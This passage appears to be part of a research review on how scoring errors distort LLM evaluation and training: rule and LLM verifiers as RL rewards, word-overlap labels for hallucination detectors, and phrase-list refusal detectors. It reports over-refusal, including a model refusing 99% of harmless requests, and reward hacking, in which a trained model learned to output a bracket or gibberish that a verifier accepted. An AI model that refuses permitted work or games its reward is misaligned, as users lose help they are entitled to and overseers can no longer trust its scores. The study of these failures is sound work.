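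The LLM verifier on the 500 MATH answers would fail this test, because it could have recovered at most 52 false rejections and would have accepted 168 wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tested judges that do have access to the reference. Their results below are for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematical sets for rule-based scoring.

| Grading | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone (Math-Verify) | 98.8% | 87.7% |
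| Small general model alone | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| Rule, then small general model | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Trained verifier alone | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Rule, then trained verifier | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct. On the answers the rule had rejected, the small model's precision was 52%, so it barely passes the test and accepts almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. The trained verifier's precision was 86%, so it clearly improves on the rule.

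The combination should become more useful as models improve. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so the judge has fewer chances to accept one, and a larger share of the answers the rule rejects are correct.

### The score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a verifier marks each attempt, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. The verifier's errors then affect what the model learns. Cai and colleagues describe them with two rates: ρ₁, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and ρ₀, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise,

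average reward of a correct answer − average reward of a wrong answer = (1 − ρ₁) − ρ₀.

If a scorer rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the average reward for correct answers is only 0.7 higher than for wrong ones, instead of 1. If the errors are random, training still favours correct answers, but the weaker signal slows learning.

Real scoring errors depend on how an answer is written, so they aren't random. In GRPO, a common training method, the model learns from differences in score between its attempts at the same problem. Tao and colleagues point out that if a rule rejects every attempt because it can't parse the format, the model learns nothing from that problem. This affects the hardest problems most, because their answers are the most difficult to check.

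False rejections can limit how good a model becomes, not just slow its training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with the rule-based Math-Verify alone and once with a small general model re-checking the answers it rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests peaked at 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with both, and further training did not close the gap. On general science, where Math-Verify accepts under half of the correct answers, the difference was 3.6 points.

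False acceptances are more dangerous because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. When they used it in training, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the scores GPT-4o gave the same answers fell. The model had learned to output a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted, and the model's accuracy then collapsed. In the general science run, even the best version of the model scored 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training.

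They then tested many verifiers directly by pairing real problems with worthless answers, such as stray symbols, meaningless text or a claim that the answer is right. Some verifiers accepted one kind of worthless answer more than 70% of the time. Larger models usually made fewer of these errors, but a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 38% of one kind. Verifiers trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning did best, accepting about 1% or less of the main kinds. Training with one of these verifiers showed no sign of collapse.

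A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. The small general model that raised accuracy to 57.3% was also easy to fool, and several attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. Training presumably still worked because the model being trained never exploited this weakness, but a more capable model might.

Cai and colleagues compared several rewards on six mathematics tests, five of which Huang and colleagues also used. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

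| Model | Before training | Rule | LLM judge | Rule, some rejections re-checked | Re-checked and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The LLM judge was a worse reward than the rule for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Re-checking the rule's rejections helped only one model, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. A likely reason is that Cai and colleagues re-checked only a random tenth of the rejections, so most false rejections remained, and their LLM verifier accepts many wrong answers.

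The last column uses the re-checks differently, to estimate ρ₁ and adjust the training for it. An accepted answer gets the weight ρ₁ and a rejected one gets ρ₁ − 1. If ρ₁ is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer then passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and on average training no longer penalises it for its format. A wrong answer that the rule always rejects has a weight of −0.8, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. This adjustment beat the plain rule for all four models.

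The correction assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. Cai and colleagues tested it when this is false by making the verifier reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, while accepting 20% of wrong answers in every format. Without the correction, training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. With it, accuracy rose to 31.9%, so the correction still works when rejection rates differ this much.

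Tao and colleagues combine a rule with a reward model instead of a judge. The rule puts each answer in a group with rewards close to 0 or a group with rewards close to 1, and the reward model only ranks the answers within each group. A correct answer that the rule rejects can still get a slightly higher reward than a bad one, but the reward model cannot move an answer from the lower group to the upper one. After training on problems that are easy to check, Qwen3-4B scored 66.3% on two sets of hard-to-check problems, compared with 57.1% for the rule alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone. After training on problems that are hard to check, the lead over the rule was only 2.3 points, probably because the rule then puts many correct answers in the lower group.

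## Do word-overlap labels distort the evaluation of hallucination detectors?

Word-overlap labels distort the evaluation enough to change which detector looks best. Word-overlap scorers tend to mark long answers wrong, and many detectors rate long answers as more likely to be hallucinated, so the two can agree for a reason that has little to do with whether the answers are true. In one study, answer length alone beat six hallucination detectors when ROUGE-L supplied the correctness labels, but came fifth of seven when an LLM judge supplied them. Using a judge's labels removes most of this distortion, but can introduce a similar one if the judge and the detector share a model or favour the same style.

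### How researchers test a detector

A hallucination detector is a monitor that estimates whether an answer is false, usually without access to a reference answer. Researchers normally test one in four steps:

1. A language model answers a few thousand questions.
2. The detector gives each answer a suspicion score.
3. A scorer compares each answer with the reference. If the result reaches a pass mark, such as a ROUGE-L of 0.3, the answer gets the label "correct", and otherwise "wrong".
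4. The researchers calculate the AUROC, treating the answers labelled wrong as the faulty ones.

Most detectors look for signs that the model was unsure of its answer. Common ones are:

- **Sequence probability** multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A low product counts as suspicious.
- **Perplexity** uses the average probability per token instead, so a long answer isn't automatically more suspicious.
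- **Semantic entropy** samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- **EigenScore** and **eRank** measure how varied the model's internal activations are, EigenScore across several sampled answers and eRank within a single one.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the scorers that 14 earlier papers used to test such methods. Nine used word overlap, two of them alongside an LLM judge. The score an answer needed to count as correct also varied, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for ROUGE-L alone.

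### What random label errors do

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share *b* of the answers labelled wrong are really correct. Let *A* be the AUROC that the detector would have with perfect labels. To calculate the measured AUROC, take one answer from each labelled group. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, there are four cases:

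| Answer labelled correct | Answer labelled wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector's ranking fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| really correct | really wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| really wrong | really wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really correct | really correct | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| really wrong | really correct | ab | 1 − A |

In the two middle rows, both answers are of the same kind, so the detector can only guess. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

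measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

For example, if a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the labels have a = 0.05 and b = 0.40, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.665, which makes a good detector look mediocre. These values of a and b are plausible for a scorer that rejects many correct answers.

As long as a + b is below 1, random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors keep their order. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate "unbiased" in this case, but their algebra shows that the errors preserve only the ranking, not the AUROC values. The smaller gaps between detectors also make the ranking harder to measure. Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would score less than 0.03 apart under the labels in the example, so sampling error could more easily reverse their order.

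Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a version with a single error rate *p*, in which measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p. This is the formula above with a = b = p, which fits a dataset where correct and wrong answers are about equally common. If one group is smaller, the same error rate leaves it with a larger share of mislabelled answers.

This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose a scorer accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of correct ones. If the model answers half of the questions correctly, 10 of every 60 answers labelled wrong are correct, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.75. If the model answers 95% correctly, 19 of every 24 answers labelled wrong are correct, and the same detector's AUROC appears to be 0.56. A researcher could easily conclude that hallucinations are harder to detect in strong models, when the scorer's errors caused the drop.

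### When labels and detector both follow length

Random errors can't make a bad detector look good, but errors that follow the same feature as the detector can. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and length has nothing to do with correctness. The scorer recognises a correct answer only if it is short:

| Answers | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| short and correct | 25 | correct |
| long and correct | 25 | wrong |
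| short and wrong | 25 | wrong |
| long and wrong | 25 | wrong |

If length is unrelated to correctness, a detector that only flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. The measured AUROC compares the 25 answers labelled correct, which are all short, with the 75 labelled wrong. Of those 75, the 50 long answers rank as more suspect than the answers labelled correct, and the 25 short ones tie with them. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is (50 + 12.5) / 75 = 0.83.

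A perfect detector gives every wrong answer a high score and every correct answer the same low one. Of the 75 answers labelled wrong, 50 are actually wrong and score higher than every answer labelled correct. The other 25 are long correct answers, which tie with the answers labelled correct. The measured AUROC is again 0.83, so evaluation with these labels can't distinguish a perfect detector from one that only measures length.

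A real detector's scores can depend on answer length even if nobody designed them to. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a 15-token answer 0.21, so the longer answer looks less certain even though the probability per token is the same. Some versions of semantic entropy use the same product, so they may also depend on length. If a detector instead rates long answers as more reliable, word-overlap labels make it look worse than it is.

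Santilli and colleagues prove that any feature, not only length, biases the AUROC if it affects both the scorer's errors and the detector. Rare words, for instance, could raise a model's uncertainty and lower the answer's overlap with the reference. A trained detector may be especially exposed, because it can learn to predict the scorer's mistakes if the same faulty scorer produced its training and test labels.

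### Comparing seven scorers

To find out whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested 8 detection methods on 4 question sets and 4 models of about 7 billion parameters each, varying only the scorer that supplied the labels. The 7 scorers included ROUGE-L, SQuAD's token F1, embedding similarity and LLM judges. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and answers in that format lose many points when the reference is a name or a year.

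Two baselines counted the tokens or characters in an answer and treated longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated. They were competitive with the real detectors under most of the word-overlap and embedding scorers, but ranked last under the LLM judges. The ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and trained detectors also changed a lot from one scorer to another. Random label errors would have left the order roughly the same.

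To find out which ranking was right, the team also collected human ratings of 450 answers, with four raters for each. The LLM judges agreed best with the raters. The recall version of ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 1 came second. It requires every word of the reference in the right order but doesn't penalise extra words. The usual ROUGE-L's agreement with the raters depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best pass mark differed between question sets. With some pass marks, the overlap and embedding scorers gave nearly every answer the same label, so they agreed with the raters no more than chance would predict.

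The recall version is an alternative when a judge is too expensive, because its labels don't depend on answer length. But it agrees less well with human judgments, and a model can pass by listing several candidate answers.

The human ratings cover only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family. If that judge scored answers from its own family too highly, the comparison would not show how it scores answers from other models. The raters also relied on the reference answers, some of which may be wrong.

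### The drop from 0.852 to 0.584

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with different data. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD as briefly as possible. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a pass mark of 0.3 and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows the AUROCs on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no examples.

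| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length alone | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

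For both models, answer length is the best detector with ROUGE-L labels but ranks fifth of seven with the judge's labels, where semantic entropy ranks first. The next-best detectors under ROUGE-L, eRank and EigenScore, are also among the most strongly correlated with length, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89.

Random errors in ROUGE-L's labels can't explain these results. On this dataset, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, and the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were correct. By the formula above, random errors on that scale would have lowered Perplexity's score from 0.584 to 0.56 or less, but its score with ROUGE-L's labels was 0.852.

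The judge's own errors are an unlikely explanation too. Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions:

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision and recall here refer to the "hallucination" labels, so about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were correct. The paper's abstract describes ROUGE's precision as extremely low, which matches the figures, but a later passage describes it as high.

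Of the answers the judge rejected, 26% were correct. If the agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, about 3% of the answers it accepted were wrong. If these errors were random and equally common in the full dataset, Perplexity's true AUROC would be about 0.62, still far below 0.852.

However, the researchers deliberately chose some of these 200 answers because the two scorers disagreed on them, which makes ROUGE-L look worse than it usually is. On Mistral's full set of answers, ROUGE-L's precision against the judge's labels averages 0.629 over the three datasets, so more than a third of its hallucination labels are still wrong by that standard.

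The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 45.9%", also needs care because it divides the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 by the lower number. Dividing by the higher number, the usual way to state a drop, gives 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing would score. Relative to that baseline, Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

In 8 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset without examples in the prompt, the AUROC was higher with the judge's labels than with word-overlap labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and that of Perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. Word-overlap labels therefore don't inflate all results, and a researcher can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

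The size of the distortion also depends on how the model writes. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, Perplexity averaged 0.78 for Llama over the three datasets under both scorers. For Mistral, it still fell from about 0.80 to 0.64 when the scorer changed.

The Perplexity result on Mistral is also puzzling because its correlation with answer length is −0.42, so a shared length bias should have lowered its score under ROUGE-L instead of raising it. The study may have scored each detector in whichever direction gave an AUROC above 0.5. Twelve of the AUROCs without examples lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and none lies below 0.5, which would be very unlikely if detectors close to chance had all been scored in a fixed direction. If so, the 0.852 means that ROUGE-L tended to mark low-perplexity answers as wrong, and those answers tended to be long. The score would still come largely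 from length, but anyone who treated high perplexity as the sign of a hallucination, as is normal, would not obtain it.

### Repeating the same sentence

Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers without changing their meaning, by repeating sentences, and then recalculated the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels.

| Dataset | Original | 1 repeat | 2 repeats | 4 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
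| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating an answer can change its label because ROUGE-L penalises length. A correct three-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.50 and passes. The same answer written twice has six words, scores 0.29 and is labelled a hallucination.

In the experiment, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 while the facts in the answers stayed the same. Repetition can change the detector's suspicion scores as well as the labels, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the labels. Running the same test with the judge's labels would have separated the two effects.

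### Length is also a real warning sign

A good detector need not ignore length, because wrong answers are often longer. A model may add detail to support a false claim, and each additional claim could also be wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on a dataset with very uneven answer lengths, one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

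Length baselines can therefore do well even with good labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with five examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. The same baseline reached 0.721 for Llama, where Perplexity scored 0.784. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with labels from several judges, answer length was among the three best methods in 31% of their tests, compared with 12.5% for semantic entropy. Length baselines came last in the study by Santilli and colleagues, perhaps partly because its prompt asked for one complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length.

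A detector thus has to show that it adds something to length. Several 2026 papers check this in different ways:

- *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) calculates the AUROC separately for answers of similar length. Its detector scores between 0.955 and 0.980 in four length bands, and beats an LLM judge used as a detector in all of them. In the longest tenth of answers it falls to 0.865, but that group has only 31 answers.
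- *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures the correlation between its confidence score and length after removing the effect of correctness. On PopQA, correlations of −0.13 to −0.16 almost disappear. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.17 remains for two of the three models.
- *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors that read a model's internal activations with a baseline that sees only the text. If a high AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's, the paper treats the result as a possible artefact of the benchmark.

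The second check also depends on the correctness labels. If long correct answers are labelled "wrong", removing the label's effect also removes some of the length effect the researchers want to find.

### Choosing the scorer that suits the detector

When several scorers are in common use, a researcher can also choose the one that favours a new method, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice could improve a method's ranking. They counted how often each detection method ranked in the top three, first with labels from several LLM judges and then with the scorer and settings most favourable to that method.

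| Method | Top three with several judges | Top three with the most favourable scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that anyone selected a scorer this way. But they show that a method's high ranking means little if it was tested with only one scorer.

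Using a judge only partly solves this problem, because a different prompt, a different judge or a second run of the same judge can change some labels. With a single judge, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between published detectors. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore calculate the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and average the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

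### What newer detector papers do

Many newer papers no longer use word overlap to label answers, but some still do. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (October 2025) counts an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.5. When the reference is one word, any answer longer than three words is therefore labelled wrong, even if it is correct. *DRIFT* (January 2026) calls string matching unreliable and uses GPT-4o to label answers instead. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a shared benchmark with 16 detectors and 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini for all its labels.

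One of the most recent is *CHORD* (October 2026), a detector that reads a model's internal activations and is designed to work on models outside its training data. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) reject ROUGE-L explicitly because it causes label errors. Their judge, GPT-4o, sees the question, a list of acceptable answers and, where available, a list of known wrong answers. It then labels each answer "correct", "hallucination" or, for answers such as "I don't know", "abstention". The labelling protocol includes no human check.

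These papers treat abstentions differently. *CHORD* counts them as free of hallucination, *OpenHalDet* leaves them out, and *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. A detector that flags every "I don't know" would therefore gain under the rule in *The Illusion of Progress* and lose under the one in *CHORD*. The effect can be large because models can abstain often. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama declined to answer 19% of NQ-Open questions and 22% of SQuAD questions when it had examples in the prompt.

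Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they all use a judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Janiak and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity, while Deng and colleagues report 0.707 and 0.655. Prompts, judges, sampling and the treatment of abstentions could all contribute to the difference.

### When the judge and the detector make the same mistakes

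A judge's errors can favour a detector in the same way as ROUGE-L's. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same language model serves as the judge and as part of the detector. If the model has learned a common misconception, the detector won't flag an answer that repeats it, and the judge may mark that answer correct even though it contradicts the reference, so the evaluation would count the detector's miss as a success.

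A judge and a detector that use different models can also be biased by the same writing style. Some detectors use the model's stated confidence or look for cautious wording. If the judge more readily marks confident-sounding answers as correct, it will tend to accept the same confident errors that these detectors miss. Santilli and colleagues suggest vocabulary and writing style as possible shared influences, but did not test them.

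A detector may also have an advantage if the same judge labels its training and test data. Deng and colleagues trained *CHORD* on GPT-4o's labels for some models' answers and tested it on GPT-4o's labels for other models' answers. Its average AUROC was 0.804, against 0.715 for the best competitor, which needs no training. If GPT-4o consistently misjudges a certain type of answer, *CHORD* could have learned the same error, while the competitor could not. This probably doesn't explain most of the lead, because three other detectors trained on the same labels scored close to chance on the new models. Human labels for the test answers would settle the question.

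The number of wrong labels limits how much damage such shared errors can do. A share (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs in an AUROC calculation has two correct labels. At worst, the errors decide all the other pairs in the detector's favour, or all of them against it. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on the correctly labelled pairs, this gives:

| Share of wrong labels in each group | All errors hurt the detector | Random errors | All errors help the detector |
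|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, b = 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

With labels like those of a word-overlap scorer (the second set), the measured AUROC could be anything from worse than chance to very good. With labels that a good judge can achieve (the first set), it is off by at most 0.07. That is accurate enough to tell a strong detector from a useless one, but a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 could still come entirely from mistakes that the judge and the detector share.

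## Do word-pattern detectors distort measured refusal and the monitoring of reasoning?

Word-pattern detectors can distort both measured refusal and the monitoring of reasoning. Safety evaluations often have no reference answer and use word patterns to detect a behaviour. A program may search a reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and count a match as a refusal, or search a model's written reasoning for signs that the model used a hint. The error varies a lot. One phrase list agreed with people on 90% of replies, while another missed 44% of refusals. For one type of hint, models seemed to admit using it in 97% of cases according to one detector and 54% according to another.

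### Refusal phrase lists

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect a refusal: search for listed phrases, run a classifier trained on refusals, or ask an LLM judge. Phrase search takes the least computation and always gives the same result for the same reply. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) converts each reply to lower case and checks whether it starts with one of nearly 20 phrases, including "sorry", "i cannot", "it's not ethical" and "no,". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies requests from people who defend computer systems, searches replies using regular expressions, patterns that can each match several wordings.

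Phrase lists make two kinds of error. They count a refusal as compliance if its wording isn't on the list, and they count a helpful answer as a refusal if it happens to contain a listed phrase. These invented replies show how both errors depend on where the program looks:

| Reply | Refusal? | Listed phrase at the start | Listed phrase anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot help with that. | yes | refusal | refusal |
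| I understand the worry, but I cannot help with that. | yes | compliance | refusal |
| That could hurt someone. Let's talk about something else. | yes | compliance | compliance |
| I'm sorry to hear about your laptop. Try restarting it. | no | refusal | refusal |
| Call the bank first. I cannot say how long it will take. | no | compliance | refusal |

On a yes-or-no question, a list that includes "no," would also count a correct "No, it isn't" as a refusal. Like exact match, these patterns are also sensitive to small differences in typing. The original pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) missed replies containing "can't" or "I'm" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, so the paper converts all apostrophes before matching.

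If the prompts are harmful, a detector that misses a refusal makes the model look less safe than it is, and one that counts a helpful answer as a refusal makes it look safer. If the prompts are harmless, the first error understates the model's excessive caution and the second overstates it.

Both errors can be large. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared a keyword list with human consensus on replies from 32 models to dangerous biology requests. The list matched the human consensus on 77.5% of the replies (kappa 0.54). Of the replies it flagged as refusals, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals because they used indirect wording. These figures imply a sample of 200 replies, with a true refusal rate of 47% and a measured rate of 28.5%. A language model fine-tuned on human refusal labels matched the consensus more often (90.0%, kappa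 0.80), and Quan and colleagues used it for their main results.

The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* err in the other direction. On 200 replies that three authors had labelled, the patterns matched the majority label 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.60) and classed 50.0% as refusals, more than the authors did. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for the overall rate, but comparisons between models could still be wrong in either direction if some models apologise more than others when they help.

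### Agreement with people on XSTest

XSTest's 450 prompts mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about annihilating bed bugs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used XSTest to compare phrase matching with WildGuard, a trained classifier. Three of the authors labelled one reply to each prompt, and all three agreed on 401 of them.

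| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching with the human consensus (401 replies) | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| WildGuard with the human consensus (401 replies) | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| One annotator with another | 89.7–95.3% | 0.79–0.91 |

Phrase matching therefore made about 40 errors on these replies, and WildGuard about 15. The last row covers all the replies, including those on which people disagreed, so it does not show that phrase matching is nearly as good as a person. On the same replies, phrase matching agreed with the individual annotators 84.1% to 87.6% of the time, and WildGuard 88.0% to 94.9%.

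WildGuard's advantage is smaller on ambiguous replies. Its agreement with the majority label falls to 89.5% over all 450 replies, which implies that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 contested ones. In one of these, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information about bed bugs. In another, it answered a request for a restaurant suggestion by asking what food the friend liked. Joad and colleagues consider such replies ambiguous rather than misclassified. However, WildGuard tends to label them as refusals, so a model that often hedges or asks for details before helping will look more cautious than most people would judge it.

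Some evidence also supports using phrase lists on XSTest. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses one to measure refusals of harmless prompts, and cites an earlier study in which three annotators' judgments closely matched string matching. The paper also found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, usually reported fewer such refusals than the list did. The exception was a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The list found refusals in 0.4% of its replies and Llama Guard 3 in 3.2%, probably because base models don't reliably use the standard refusal phrases. A phrase list is therefore a poor way to measure how training changes refusal, because training also changes how a model words its refusals.

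### Answers inside apparent refusals

Many replies are neither clear refusals nor clear answers. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators labelled 500 pairs of replies and agreed 95.8% of the time. Agreement was 97.2% for refusals, 78.6% for compliance and 48.6% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was high because 86% of the sample were refusals. The paper's detector, a keyword filter followed by a language model, had an F1 of about 0.98 on refusals but 0.53 to 0.55 on partial refusals.

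An LLM judge can recognise refusals that use no standard phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit from implicit non-compliance, and its judge agreed with the final human label in 95 of 100 cases on whether a reply complied (kappa 0.857). But a study of survey questions found that adding a judge to a phrase list doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models opinion-survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa, each to be answered with a number on a scale. The refusal detector first searched for common phrases, and then a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, judged the full reply. To check for false refusals, three people read 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals. They found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer, typically a number inside a long,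 cautious explanation. These were not borderline cases, since the annotators agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.976).

Before the annotation, Zahraei and colleagues ran a rule-based screen for such replies on the same sample. Annotators confirmed 123 of the 138 replies it flagged and disputed none of the 345 it labelled clear refusals. The screen flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 judged refusals, compared with 27.6% of the sample. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap in a simple random sample of 500. The sample may have contained too few replies from the models that hedge most, in which case the true share of false refusals is above 27.2%.

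The study's main measure is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones. The table shows its value before and after relabelling the flagged replies as answers.

| Model | Difference before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |

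Overall, models still refused sensitive questions more often, and 19 of the 26 had a positive difference, compared with 21 before. But the result for FANAR almost disappeared. The changes for FANAR and Aya together are larger than the change in the average, so the other 24 models must have risen slightly. A detector error that barely changes an average can therefore invalidate the result for a single model, especially one that writes long, cautious replies.

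Removing the flagged replies strengthened a second claim in the paper. Zahraei and colleagues argue that when a model refuses a sensitive question, its internal probabilities for the possible answers are closer to the survey results than the answers it gives openly. The removal widened this gap in accuracy from 0.025 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Harmless control prompts

A high refusal rate on harmful prompts can mean that a model recognises harm, or that it refuses nearly everything. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs harmless control prompts on similar subjects in the same format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones, and call the difference the harm gap.

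In one unusual prompt format, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. The harm gap, the difference between these two rates, was therefore 0 for Llama and 61 points for Qwen. A test with only harmful prompts would favour Llama because it would leave out the harmless requests. The evaluator also needs the same prompts in ordinary form as a baseline. A 99% refusal rate on harmless prompts points to a serious problem with the format if the model normally refuses 10% of them, but not if it normally refuses 95%.

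Control prompts can also expose a faulty detector. Zhang and colleagues used a binary judge to detect successful jailbreaks, meaning replies in which the model gave harmful help despite its safety training. There is nothing to jailbreak on ordinary harmless prompts, yet the judge labelled 61% to 70% of the replies as successful jailbreaks. On harmful prompts, the share of replies it labelled as jailbreaks was within one percentage point of the share that weren't refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore call it a non-refusal detector and report no jailbreak success rates from it.

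That description fits the harmful prompts better than the harmless ones. The four models refused 1% to 16% of ordinary harmless prompts, so a pure non-refusal detector would have reported success for 84% to 99% of the replies. The judge was somewhat more selective, but on harmful prompts its output still added almost no information beyond the refusal rate. Such a judge can score a reply as a success even if the reply declines in words that aren't on the judge's list, or answers without any usable harmful content.

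Their refusal judge had a different fault. It counted replies as refusals when they merely repeated the prompt. An exact-match rule for checking whether models had understood the prompts also rejected nearly verbatim restatements. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects, six of which made the models look safer. They suggest that such errors last longer because a broken safety test tends to show that no attack succeeded, and that result is reassuring, so nobody investigates it.

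### Planted hints in written reasoning

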